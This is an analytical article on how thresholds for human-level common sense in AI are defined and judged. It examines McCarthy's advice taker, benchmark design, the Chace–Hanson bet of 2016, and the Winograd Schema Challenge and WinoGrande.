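# Human-level common sense in AI: how thresholds are defined, measured and judged

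## What common sense is, and what a threshold for it has to state

Common sense is everyday knowledge of how things and people behave, and the ability to apply that knowledge in new situations. Almost all adults have it. They expect a glass to break when it lands on concrete, and they know that a friend who has left the room did not see what happened next. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have tried to build machines with common sense since the 1950s. Progress was slow for most of that time, and even programs that played chess better than any person could not predict what would happen if someone knocked the board off the table.

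Forecasters have long asked when machines will have common sense, and the answer depends heavily on the threshold, which is the stated level of performance at which a capability counts as reached. For common sense, people tend to have one of two levels in mind. Full human-level common sense is as broad and reliable as an ordinary adult's. Rudimentary common sense is partial and fails more often, but it may still be enough for much paid work. Someone could reasonably expect the rudimentary kind decades before the full kind, or expect the economic effects to come only with something close to the full kind, if a few persistent failures turn out to matter a lot in practice.

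### Definitions since 1959

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, gave the earliest definition of common sense that researchers still cite. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the advice taker, a program that would improve when someone told it things. McCarthy wrote that such a program has common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

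In his example, a man sitting at his desk at home wants to get to the airport, and his car is also at home. McCarthy wrote sixteen premises in logical notation. Some give locations (the home and the airport are in the same county). Others are general rules: a person can walk between two points in a walkable place, and can drive between two points in a drivable one if he is at the car. One premise is the goal. The program should work out from these premises that walking to the car and then driving it gets the man to the airport, and issue the instruction to start walking.

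None of this existed as running code, but McCarthy attached a condition that is useful to anyone setting a threshold. Apart from the goal and the man's present location, every premise had to be something that a machine competent at finding its way around would already have in memory, and no premise could be tailored to this particular trip. Otherwise the programmer would have supplied the common sense. Testers of modern language models have a similar worry about contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. McCarthy did not say how wide "sufficiently wide" is, which a threshold would have to specify.

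*Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (Davis and Marcus, 2015), a review in *Communications of the ACM*, describes common sense mostly through examples. People know that sticking a pin into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot, not the pin, and that they can't make a salad out of a polyester shirt. A robot waiter should not pour wine into a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom. By Davis and Marcus's count, researchers had good theories of only four kinds of common-sense reasoning: reasoning about categories, time, actions and their effects, and the direction in which linked quantities move (the price goes up, so sales go down).

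They attributed the slow progress partly to a "long tail". A few situations come up all the time, and a vast number come up rarely, such as a cockroach in a wine glass, which texts seldom mention and a robot waiter will seldom need to know about. A system that handles the common situations therefore improves quickly to a mediocre level and then very slowly.

Davis and Marcus drew two conclusions from this that are in some tension. They wrote that partial success may be perfectly acceptable, even extremely valuable, for a given application. But they also doubted that a little common-sense reasoning is very useful, because any isolated fact so rarely applies, and they suspected that the benefits come only once most of the work is done. Their doubt was mainly about facts that projects collected piecemeal, and it seems weaker for language models, which learn an enormous number of facts at once.

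Other writers emphasize prediction. For a bet he made in 2016, Calum Chace described common sense as a mental model of the world that lets one predict the results of actions. He borrowed an example from Murray Shanahan, a professor at Imperial College London, in which someone throws a chair from a stage into the audience. Any person can foresee that people will throw up their hands to protect themselves, that the chair will probably do some damage, and that people will be upset. A machine without common sense would have very little idea what would happen. It's a good example because hardly anyone has seen such an event, so memory of similar cases isn't enough to predict the outcome. A system that understood only falling furniture or only human feelings would also predict only part of it.

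In *Common sense in artificial intelligence… by 2026?*, a blog post about the same bet, the computer scientist Daniel Lemire took a view almost opposite to McCarthy's. He described common sense as a set of heuristics that almost all human beings quickly acquire, neither rule-based nor entirely logical. For example, people know that stoves are hot, and that few people own twelve toasters, so an online shop should not advertise toasters to someone who has just bought one. Lemire thought each heuristic was easy to program but the whole collection was hard to pin down, so the test he proposed, learning unfamiliar video games, relies on variety.

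The phrase "almost all human beings" is an important part of that definition, and the same idea appears elsewhere. The Machine Common Sense programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, defined common sense as the basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things in ways that nearly all people share and that can be expected of them without debate. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) repeats this definition and claims that no official and sufficiently broad definition exists outside psychology.

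The boundaries of common sense are also disputed. *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (2024) collects published definitions, including one in which Ernest Davis separates common sense from encyclopedic knowledge, expert knowledge and anything that schools explicitly teach. In another, from 2002, McCarthy gives "London is in the south of England" as an example of common-sense knowledge, which Davis's definition would seem to exclude as encyclopedic. A quiz could include or exclude a whole class of questions depending on which definition it follows, and language models are very good at encyclopedic questions.

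There is more agreement on the main areas that common sense covers. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, write that it is usually understood as a broad body of background knowledge not centred on any single skill. Most lists can be reduced to objects, time, other minds and social norms. Knowledge about objects includes knowing that you can pull with a string but not push with it, an example from Forbus in *Evaluating revolutions in artificial intelligence from a human perspective*. Knowledge about time and distance includes knowing that nobody walks from Central Park to the Golden Gate Bridge in fifteen minutes. Viewers of *The Godfather* use their understanding of other minds to recognise a severed horse's head in a bed as a threat. A cleaning robot that put the cat away on a shelf while tidying would lack knowledge of a social norm.

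### Having the knowledge and using it

A system can hold all these facts and still behave foolishly. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, built their definition around this: common sense is the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge to achieve ordinary, practical goals. Knowing whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear wins a trivia game. When one person tells another to use some common sense, the request is for something else, namely to let background knowledge change what they do next. On their account people spend much of the day in routine and turn to common sense when something unexpected interrupts it. So a good part of the skill is noticing that the moment has come and picking out the relevant knowledge, quickly. A test that hands over a neat question has already done that part for the machine. (McCarthy saw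 something similar: he placed whatever intelligence the advice taker might have in the procedures that choose the premises, and none in the deduction itself.)

Gevers and Daelemans tested how well scores on common-sense benchmarks predict performance on other tasks. (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems.) They ran 23 language models on four well-known benchmarks and on eight other tasks that require the same sort of background knowledge in richer contexts, such as recognising sarcasm or understanding an indirect request. The benchmark scores were most useful for predicting performance on two of the eight, tracking what a character wrongly believes and following the physical state of objects through a story. They predicted performance on the other six inconsistently or not at all. On average, a model moved six places between its benchmark ranking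 and its ranking on another task. Once the researchers allowed for model size, model family and scores on tests unrelated to common sense, no individual correlation remained statistically significant.

That last result is weaker than it may seem, because an analysis of only 23 models has little statistical power. Some of the eight tasks were also very small (one had 31 items), and all the models were open-weight, with at most 72 billion parameters, and well short of the strongest systems. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about treating a high score on one common-sense test as a sign of common sense in general.

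Forbus points out that professional reasoning depends on common-sense reasoning, because people describe their problems in everyday terms. A doctor, for example, has to translate a patient's own account of the symptoms into medical terms before applying any medical knowledge.

### The five choices

Saying that a machine must be "as good as people" leaves most of the threshold unspecified. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) shows how much the answer can depend on the missing details, using the neighbouring idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most mental tasks. The paper examines the claim that current systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Tested against six families of definition with evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under the one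 based on task performance and failed under three others. It could not be judged under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing labour, and the sixth position does not allow yes-or-no answers. One author selected the definitions and did all the scoring, so the tally is best read as an illustration. Still, the paper seems right that a phrase like "better than the average human" leaves out which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

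A usable threshold for common sense has to state the tasks, the people the AI is compared with, the statistic, the test setup, and who decides and by what date.

Whether a model counts as having human-level common sense can depend on which tasks the definition includes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides human cognition into ten equally weighted areas and makes "commonsense" a small part of one of them, worth 2% of the total. Its sample questions include what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. GPT-4, OpenAI's model from 2023, gets full marks on this part. The paper classifies understanding other people's beliefs under reasoning instead, and on that item GPT-4 scores zero while GPT-5, from 2025, gets full marks. Many definitions of common sense include understanding other minds. If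 that item were counted as common sense, the same results would put the date at which models passed the test about two years later.

There are now many tasks for testing common sense. In 2015 Davis and Marcus said that the field had essentially no benchmarks for it. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that Davis later reviewed 139 benchmarks and found noisy labels, narrow coverage and a lack of clarity about what they measured.

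A human baseline is the score of people on the same benchmark, and it depends on who is tested and how hard they try. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a "well-educated adult", but explain that a perfect score represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, which is a much higher standard than a college degree. Often there is no proper human comparison. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) lists the lack of consistent human baselines among the common faults of reasoning benchmarks, along with multiple-choice formats and leaked data.

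Then someone has to choose a statistic. Under an average standard, a system passes when its mean score equals or exceeds the human baseline. Under a worst-case standard, it passes only when it no longer fails tasks that almost everyone can do. Other standards fall between these two. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models while varying an exponent, p, in the rule that combines their scores across abilities. The standard formula of this type raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 it gives the ordinary average, and as p falls the weakest score counts for more. A system that scores 90 in one area and 30 in another gets 60 at p = 1 and 45 at p = −1, and its result approaches 30, its worst score, as p approaches minus infinity. Hendrycks and colleagues use a plain sum, and they warn that it can hide a critical failure, because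 a system could score 90% overall with no long-term memory.

One reason to favour average performance as the standard is that a person who makes one silly mistake a month is still a normal colleague. The argument for a worst-case standard is that people rely on common sense without checking it, as diners do when they let a human waiter pour without inspecting each glass first.

The test setup consists of the instructions, tools and surrounding software with which a model runs. It includes whether the model may search the web, and whether it may answer each question ten times and keep the most common answer. Hendrycks and colleagues object that search tools can hide a poor memory, and they recommend rephrasing questions to catch models that have trained on the originals. Gevers and Daelemans compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer options, instead of having it write an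 answer. This method keeps conditions identical across models but is very different from how people use them.

Finally, someone has to give the verdict by a set date, because a prediction with no deadline can never be proved wrong. The usual method is to write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a bet or forecasting question, in enough detail that any honest reader would reach the same result. Chace doubted that anyone could define common sense that precisely, so he and his opponent agreed on an impartial judge instead. Judges can respond to things that nobody anticipated, but until they rule, nobody knows exactly what the threshold is. Aguilera Briones would also ask what the judge or the author of the rules has at stake. A company that profits from a particular verdict may still write a good criterion, but outsiders have less reason to trust it as a public standard.

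### Percentiles and time limits

Two proposals from 2023 try to make the human comparison exact. Both concern AGI, and both bring out difficulties peculiar to common sense.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks AI systems by percentiles of skilled adults. An "Emerging" system is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person, and the paper places the language models of September 2023 at this level. A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. "Skilled" means the comparison includes only people with the relevant ability, so a test of English writing leaves out people who don't read English.

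That restriction excludes hardly anyone when the ability is common sense, and scores at different percentiles are close together. If most adults get between 98 and 100 of a hundred easy questions right, the Competent and Expert levels are a question or two apart, and careless clicking could account for the difference. Percentiles work well for chess, where people differ enormously, but much less well for common sense, which interests us because everyone has it.

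Morris and colleagues also write that, to show that a system falls short of a level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, which is close to a worst-case standard. Yet they expect the pass mark to be very high but probably below 100%, which would allow some failures, because individual people's abilities are uneven too. They decline to name a figure, and they leave open whether tests should allow tools.

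In *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed comparing AI systems with human experts who have a set amount of time for each task. He calls a system a "t-AGI" if it does better than the majority of these experts at most kinds of mental work when their time limit is t. A one-second AGI must have basic intuitions about physics, such as what happens if you push a string. The one-minute tasks include common-sense reasoning, questions about short texts and simple computer chores. The one-hour tasks include most of what white-collar workers do, and the scale continues up to a year. In 2023 Ngo thought that existing systems were one-second AGIs and close to being one-minute AGIs.

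On this scale common sense comes early, well before most office work, but it is not clear that it belongs there. One commenter objected that the physicist Edward Witten can answer some questions about string theory in a second only because of years of thought, so the time he spends answering is a poor measure of the work behind the answer. Ngo replied that it is unfair to pick questions an expert has been studying, and that his framework already counts a month of new research as a month-long task. That may be a fair answer for string theory, but the objection is stronger for common sense. A person predicts the flight of the chair in a moment by drawing on decades of experience with chairs and people. Ngo's reason for choosing experts, that laypeople have so little experience of most tasks, also doesn't apply to common sense, because everybody has practised it.

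### One model, three verdicts

An invented example shows how the choices interact. Suppose a group of people answer 100 everyday questions, and individuals get 90 right on average. A majority vote, which takes the answer most people gave to each question, gets 97 right. The vote does better because individuals' mistakes are scattered, so when one person misreads question 12 and another slips on question 40, the others outvote them. A model answers the same questions and gets 93 right. Four of its seven mistakes are on questions that every person got right.

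The model scores 93, which is above the individual average of 90 but below the majority vote's 97. It also fails a worst-case standard because of the four questions. All three results come from the same answers, so a newspaper could report either that the model had reached human-level common sense or that it had missed it.

The pass is the least secure of the three. With only 100 questions, chance in which ones were selected can move a score near 93 by two or three points either way, which is about the size of the model's lead. Even a secure lead would mean less than it appears to. An employer choosing between the model and one new employee might care most about the average if all mistakes did equal harm. But colleagues and customers are prepared for the mistakes people make, and not for errors that no person would make.

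The worst-case verdict is also flawed, because the testers picked the unanimous questions by looking at these people's answers, which guarantees everyone in the group a perfect record on them. A fair comparison needs new people. If there were 60 such questions and a newcomer had a 1% chance of missing each one, the newcomer would miss at least one about 45% of the time (1 − 0.99<sup>60</sup>), so a standard that allows no misses would fail nearly half of people. Only about 3 newcomers in 1,000 would miss four or more. A worst-case standard should probably allow one or two misses, and this model would still fail it.

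## The Chace–Hanson bet of 2016

Chace's bet is a good first case because two well-informed people put money on a date and described the threshold in only a few words. The bet began with a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, who told the *Guardian* in May 2015 that machines could have common sense within a decade. Hinton, then at Google, is a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units.

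Hinton based the prediction on work at Google, which was trying to encode thoughts as vectors, or sequences of numbers (Android Authority, 2015). Researchers had already done this with single words. A program can learn a vector for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Subtracting the vector for France from the vector for Paris and adding the vector for Italy then gives a result close to the vector for Rome. He hoped that vectors for whole thoughts would let machines reason in something like the way people do.

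Press reports of the interview were fairly cautious. Android Authority wrote that thought vectors "could" give AI systems a human-like common sense. eTeknix also used "could" in its text, but under the more confident headline *AI to Develop “Common Sense” Within a Decade According to Google*. Chace reported the prediction without this caution in his book *The Economic Singularity*, in which he argues that within a few decades most people will be unable to work for money. He wrote that Hinton "expects" machines to demonstrate common sense within a decade, and that Facebook had set up a 50-person research unit to help make it happen. He was more tentative in his own conclusion, writing that by then machines would probably beat people at recognising faces and "may even be possessed of common sense".

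Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reviewed the book on his blog in July 2016. He complained that Chace thought this wave of automation was different mainly because of impressive demonstrations, of the kind people had cited in every earlier wave. Chace had argued that mass unemployment was at least possible if machines can in principle do our tasks, are approaching our ability to handle images and language, and are improving exponentially. Hanson replied that all of this could have been true for centuries, and that there might be centuries still to go.

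Hanson thought the claim about common sense was wrong, and offered 50-to-1 odds against "full human level common sense AI" within a decade, staking $5,000 against Chace's $100. He was also willing to bet on the effect on jobs. In the book, Chace had praised Hanson's enthusiasm for betting on forecasts. He accepted the bet in the comments, remarking that Hanson was really betting against Hinton's judgement.

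### What the odds imply

Hanson would gain $100 if the AI did not arrive and lose $5,000 if it did. If p is the probability that it arrives, his average gain in dollars is

100(1 − p) − 5,000p = 100 − 5,100p

This is zero when p = 100/5,100, or about 2%. Below that the bet favours Hanson, and above it the bet favours Chace.

So the bet could make sense for Chace even if he did not believe Hinton. If he thought he had only a 5% chance of winning, he would probably lose, but his expected gain would still be $155. Chace overstated Hanson's view when he wrote that Hanson thought there was no chance. The offer shows only that Hanson's probability was probably below 2%, and even that assumes Hanson was trying to make money. Hanson could win at most $100, ten years later, so he may have cared more about making the point in public.

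Lemire took the odds as a sign of great confidence and said he would side with Chace at those odds, even though he thought nobody had any idea how to give machines common sense. He argued that ten years is a long time in computing (the iPhone had not existed ten years earlier) and that companies had a large incentive to solve the problem.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, later summarized Hanson's views, which help explain his confidence. He thought the current boom looked much like earlier ones. He argued that innovation mostly consists of many small advances, so human-level AI was unlikely to arrive without much warning. In 2016 machines had very little common sense, and on this view a decade of small advances would not bring them to human level.

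According to the summary, Hanson also thought that we don't have a good sense of how much research human-level AI requires, which seems hard to reconcile with near-certainty that common sense was more than ten years away. The track record alone does not justify odds of 50 to 1. Laplace's rule of succession, a crude way to turn a run of failures into a probability, estimates the chance of success on the next try, after n failures and no successes, as 1/(n + 2). It would take 49 failed decades to reach Hanson's break-even point, and in 2016 the field was about six decades old. Most of his confidence therefore had to come from the argument about small advances. That argument was reasonable, but I think most forecasters would agree that it didn't deserve 98% confidence on its own.

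### Three wordings and two deadlines

The prediction, the offer and Chace's account of the bet set different thresholds.

| Statement | What machines would have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton's prediction, in press reports | "common sense", which Android Authority calls human-like | May 2025 |
| Hanson's offer | "full human level common sense" | 23 July 2026 |
| Chace's blog post | "common sense" | 23 July 2026 |

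Hinton's wording is the easiest to satisfy. "Human-like" describes the kind of common sense more than the amount, so a five-year-old's common sense would qualify. Hanson's phrase is much more demanding. "Full" suggests the machine's common sense has to cover everything a person's does, and "human level" suggests it has to be about as reliable.

Chace's post leaves out both qualifications. Chace also writes that common sense falls far short of consciousness or artificial general intelligence, so under his version Hanson could not win just by showing that machines still lacked some other human ability. Hanson has more room to argue under his own version, because a system that matches people in every part of common sense may not be very far from general intelligence.

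These differences could easily change the winner. By July 2026 language models could answer a huge range of everyday questions, including what happens when someone throws a chair into an audience. Under Hinton's wording or Chace's, Chace should win on the common-sense standard. Under Hanson's, the result depends on details that nobody settled in 2016. A judge who compared average scores on written questions might well rule for Chace. Hanson would have the best chance with a judge who applied a worst-case standard and looked for mistakes that no ordinary adult would make, or one who required a machine to clear a dinner table sensibly as well as talk about it.

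Hanson's wording has the best claim to be the actual terms. He used it in the offer and repeated it when Chace accepted, writing that the two of them would judge after 23 July 2026 whether "full human level common sense AI" had been achieved by that date. In his next reply, Chace proposed a judge and did not challenge the phrase. However, Chace's remark about betting on Hinton's judgement suggests that he saw no difference between Hanson's standard and Hinton's, and he published his own version of the terms at the time.

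The dates pose a similar problem. Hinton's ten years ended in May 2025, about fourteen months before the bet came due. If a machine reached the threshold between those dates, Chace would win the bet even though Hinton's prediction had come true late. But Chace's post also says that he pays if Hinton is wrong and Hanson pays if Hinton is right. Taken literally, that would make May 2025 the deadline.

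The fourteen months between the end of Hinton's decade and the bet's deadline matter because AI is progressing so fast. OpenAI released GPT-5 early in this period, in August 2025. It passed Hendrycks and colleagues' test of understanding other people's beliefs, which GPT-4 had failed. Other models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have passed the test earlier, so this doesn't show that the threshold was reached in those fourteen months. But a judge who relied on GPT-5 as evidence would have to use the later date.

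### Full and rudimentary common sense

A commenter on Hanson's review noticed the change in wording almost immediately and suggested that full human-level common sense could be a much higher standard than Hinton or Chace had meant. The commenter also asked whether a rudimentary level might be enough for AI to have a profound effect on the economy.

In a one-sentence reply, Hanson agreed that full common sense and a serious difference to the economy were separate criteria. He did not address whether he had set a higher standard than Hinton meant.

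The distinction affects what we can learn from the bet about the original disagreement. In his book about jobs, Chace listed common sense, along with better face and speech recognition, among the abilities machines might have within a decade. He found it hard to believe that the combination would not profoundly affect the job market. His argument does not require machines to have an adult's full common sense. If rudimentary common sense is enough for much paid work, which is a separate question, Hanson could win his $100 and Chace could still be right about the economy.

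Machines could also reach full common sense but change employment slowly, because companies take time to reorganise or customers prefer to deal with people. Chace would then collect $5,000 even though Hanson had been right to doubt rapid job losses. The bet was a fair test of Hanson's claim about common sense, but not a very good test of the larger claim that prompted it.

Lemire's post shows how easily a reader could assume the lower standard. He described Hinton as predicting computers with "merely" a working knowledge of the human world. He proposed a video-game test and thought it would be fine if the software played only simple games, at the level of a five-year-old. A system could pass that test and still fall far short of what Hanson had offered odds against.

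### A judge in place of a definition

Hanson first suggested settling the bet by an honour system, as he expected the answer to be clear enough that he and Chace would agree on it. An honour system works only if the result is not close, though it was natural to expect a clear result in 2016, when machines had so little common sense. Chace said he was happy to trust Hanson, but suggested appointing David Wood, whom they both knew and trusted. Hanson accepted.

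Wood chairs London Futurists, a group that discusses how technology may change society. According to his biography on the London Futurists podcast site, he co-founded Symbian, whose software ran on hundreds of millions of early smartphones, and did doctoral research in the philosophy of science. This background made him a sensible choice for a question that is partly technical and partly about what a word means.

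Using a judge also avoided some problems with written rules. Rules written in 2016 would probably have become outdated. If Chace and Hanson had made the thrown chair their official test, an ordinary chatbot would have passed it years before the deadline, whatever else it got wrong. A judge can also ignore technicalities created by literal wording. *Mantic Monday*, a column about prediction markets on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would be out of power. The rules counted him as out if something prevented him from fulfilling his duties, and *Mantic Monday* asks whether getting stuck in a lift for half an hour and missing a key meeting would qualify.

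Chace and Hanson published no guidance for Wood on which wording to use, which people to compare the machines with, or how many mistakes to allow. They also set no deadline for his decision. The lack of guidance was risky for Hanson because, at such long odds, even a small chance of an unexpected ruling is expensive. Suppose he thought there was a 1% chance of full common sense by the deadline, and a 3% chance that Wood would rule for Chace even if it had not arrived. His total chance of losing would be about 4%, and he would lose about $100 on average.

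Wood has also become much closer to Chace, one of the parties. They started a podcast together in August 2022, as they recall in London Futurists' *Anticipating 2026*, and had made well over a hundred episodes by 2026. London Futurists' *Introducing Conscium* discloses that Chace is chief marketing officer of Conscium, a company that researches machine consciousness, and that Wood sits on its advisory board.

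I would not make too much of this, since the sum is small and both men disclosed the connection publicly. Still, Hanson would have good reason to prefer a judge who did not work with Chace if he were choosing one today.

Wood's published views don't clearly favor either side. In *Disbelieve?* (2024), an essay on his blog dw2, he adopts Chace's idea of an economic singularity and argues that society should prepare for it, which puts him closer to Chace than to Hanson on the larger question. But he also writes that future automated systems "will" show creativity, compassion and "even common sense". He wrote this two years before the deadline, and the future tense suggests he did not think machines had reached that level yet. This is weak evidence, since he was describing workplace robots and other systems over the next few decades, not discussing the bet.

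### What Hinton said later

Halfway through his decade, Hinton still spoke of common sense as unsolved. In an interview that Slashdot excerpted in November 2020, he was asked whether it was the next big capability to tackle, and he agreed that it was "one of the very important things". He also said that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, was about a thousand times smaller than the brain.

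He sounded much more impressed in 2023. At *MIT Technology Review*'s EmTech Digital conference that May, he said that GPT-4 had a sort of common-sense knowledge about everything, and described a puzzle he had given it. In the puzzle, some rooms in his house are white, some blue and some yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. What should he do if he wants all the rooms to be white in two years?

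Solving this requires knowing what fading is, working out that one year is less than two, and noticing that only the blue rooms need attention. GPT-4 told Hinton to paint the blue rooms yellow. He said that this was not the natural solution but that it worked, and he called it impressive common-sense reasoning of a kind that had been very hard for older, rule-based AI. He put its reasoning at an IQ of roughly 80 or 90.

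The answer is also slightly ridiculous, because anyone who wants a white room and is going to paint it anyway will buy white paint. GPT-4 followed the rules of the puzzle correctly but missed something that most people would consider too obvious to mention.

GPT-4 did better when Hinton presented the puzzle on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023. Its answer was to repaint the blue rooms and leave the yellow ones, which would fade in time. The answer also included a warning that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and might leave the colour slightly off, a complication Hinton said he had not thought of.

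One puzzle with no human baseline can't establish how much common sense a system has. But Hinton apparently wrote this version himself, which makes it less likely that GPT-4 had seen the answer in training. The two replies are decent evidence that AI had rudimentary common sense by 2023, well within his decade, but much weaker evidence that it had full common sense. Hinton's rough estimate of an IQ of 80 or 90 is below the human average of 100, so by that estimate GPT-4 did not yet reason as well as a typical adult.

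### The outcome

The bet fell due on 23 July 2026. As of early December 2026, Wood does not appear to have ruled publicly, and there appears to be no public record of either side paying. Chace's post about the bet is still online but does not give a result. Recent episodes of the podcast discuss jobs and machine consciousness, but their descriptions do not mention a decision.

Chace, Hanson and Wood may have settled the bet privately, or may not have got round to it, so the outcome remains open. Hanson wins by default if the threshold was not reached, but the lack of a published result doesn't show that he won. If Wood publishes a ruling, his reasons will be more useful than the verdict, especially if they show whether he took the question to require common sense or full human-level common sense.

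## The Winograd Schema Challenge

Hector Levesque, whose later definition of common sense stresses using knowledge, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge in 2010 and developed it with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. The three tried to design a test of common sense that needed no judge, unlike the threshold in Chace and Hanson's bet a few years later. The test is multiple-choice, so anyone with the answer key can mark it.

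Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed the challenge in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012) as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is a person or a machine. They complained that a machine can pass the Turing test only by pretending to be someone, and that programs in Turing-style contests relied on jokes, quotations and clever asides. Two years later, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced 30% of judges that it was human, according to the Commonsense Reasoning website. Its persona was a 13-year-old boy, which helped to excuse its odd answers. The Winograd challenge uses multiple-choice questions, so a program cannot avoid them by changing the subject.

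### The trophy and the suitcase

A Winograd schema consists of two almost identical sentences. Only a word or two changes between them, but the change alters what a pronoun refers to. The name comes from Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who used such a pair in his 1972 thesis. The most famous schema is:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

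"It" means the trophy when the last word is "big" but the suitcase when the last word is "small". Grammar can't explain the difference, because the sentences have the same structure and "it" could refer to either noun in both. A program that always picks the nearest noun would answer "suitcase" twice and get one right. People get both right by using their knowledge that an object fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside, so if it doesn't fit, either the object is too big or the container is too small.

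The test includes one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. Any clue that doesn't depend on the changed word, such as the order of the nouns, points to the same answer in both sentences, so relying on it is on average no better than guessing.

The changed word could still give the answer away. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is a bad question, because a program could answer it just by learning that "pregnant" appears much more often near "women" than near "pills". In a sentence about a fast racecar passing a school bus, the designers also replaced the racecar with a delivery truck. They wanted schemas to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistical test on a large body of text would reliably give the right answers.

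In Winograd's example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence", and the verb determines whether "they" means the councillors or the demonstrators. Levesque and colleagues thought it wildly implausible that statistics about the two verbs could switch the answer, because the sentence doesn't state the background knowledge a reader needs. This was a reasonable argument against methods that count which words appear together. It is much weaker against a program that learns the probability of whole sentences from an enormous amount of text, since writing about councils and protests reflects much of what people know about them. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues later acknowledged in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that counting Google results for a phrase, the original measure of frequency, was much too simple.

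"The Winograd Schema Challenge" (2012) set the pass mark near human performance, presumably close to 100%. The strongest claim it considered was that anything that passed would very probably be thinking, but it preferred the weaker claim that anything that passed would be "engaging in behaviour that we would say shows thinking in people". The paper expected success to come from programs with explicit knowledge and rules, like McCarthy's advice taker, but said that if statistical methods worked better, "so be it".

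### The 2016 competition

The challenge ran as a competition only once, at an AI conference in New York in 2016. The speech-technology company Nuance Communications sponsored a $25,000 prize. To win it, a system had to score at least 90% in each of two rounds, according to Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*.

Only the second round was meant to use real Winograd schemas, which are hard to write. Davis, who wrote most of the early ones, wrote about three an hour. The first round had 60 ordinary pronoun problems, mostly from published texts, with no matching second sentence. In one, a donkey wishes that a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". The system has to say whether the wart, the leg or the donkey disappeared.

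Four teams entered six systems. Two systems from the University of Science and Technology of China had the best score, 35 out of 60 (58%), after the organisers corrected a punctuation problem in the input files. Before the correction, the best score was 29 (48%). IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results* gives the chance level as 44%, which is below half because some questions had more than two possible answers. No system came close to the 90% needed for the second round, so that round did not take place. The rules also offered smaller prizes to systems that scored over 65% in the first round, but no system won one.

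Even the best score was not clearly better than guessing. A program that guessed would get 26.4 questions right on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.8, and would get 35 or more right about 2% of the time. But 35 was the best of six scores, and if six programs guessed independently, at least one would reach 35 about 10% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because three of the six programs came from one team and were probably similar. A single guesser would match or beat the uncorrected score of 29 about 30% of the time.

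The pass mark of 54 out of 60 was also fairly demanding for people. Before the contest, the organisers tested a larger pool of questions on 21 participants, who gave the intended answer 91% of the time (*Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*). Someone with that accuracy would pass a single round about seven times in ten, and both rounds about half the time. The organisers reduced this problem by keeping the questions on which participants reliably agreed.

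### WinoGrande

Scores rose quickly after 2017. Researchers began to replace the pronoun with each possible answer and use a language model to calculate which of the resulting sentences was more probable. In 2018 this method answered about 64% of the original 273 schema questions correctly. By May 2019 a system built by Vid Kocijan and colleagues had reached 72.5% after extra training on similar problems. The record in November 2019 was 90.1%.

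Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), who set that record, doubted that it meant very much. They suspected that models were exploiting accidental patterns in the questions, so they built a larger and harder set, *WinoGrande*. They paid online workers to write about 77,000 questions in pairs, with a blank in place of the pronoun. Other workers checked each question, and the researchers discarded any that people found ambiguous or could answer from the few words around the blank.

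The researchers then filtered the questions automatically. A language model turned each question into a list of numbers, and 64 very simple programs predicted the answers from those numbers. The researchers removed questions that at least three-quarters of the programs got right, because programs that simple could succeed only if the wording gave the answer away. In one pair they removed, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak in one version and very strong in the other. "Weak" goes with "beginner" and "strong" with "advanced", so a program can answer by matching negative words with each other and positive words with each other, without knowing anything about climbing.

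About 12,300 questions remained after filtering, and 1,767 of them form the test. The researchers released the removed questions as training material, which brings the whole collection to almost 44,000. People scored 94.0% on the test and the best model scored 79.1%. The same model scored about 50% when it was given only the words around the blank, which suggests that the filtering had removed the most obvious clues.

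Both scores need qualification. The human score is a majority vote of three workers, which is usually more accurate than one person's answer. The model had trained on about 41,000 WinoGrande questions, and when trained on only 640 it scored 58.6%. Adults need no training, even if they have never seen such a question. Training on WinoGrande, which was built as a harder test, also produced the 90.1% on the original schemas.

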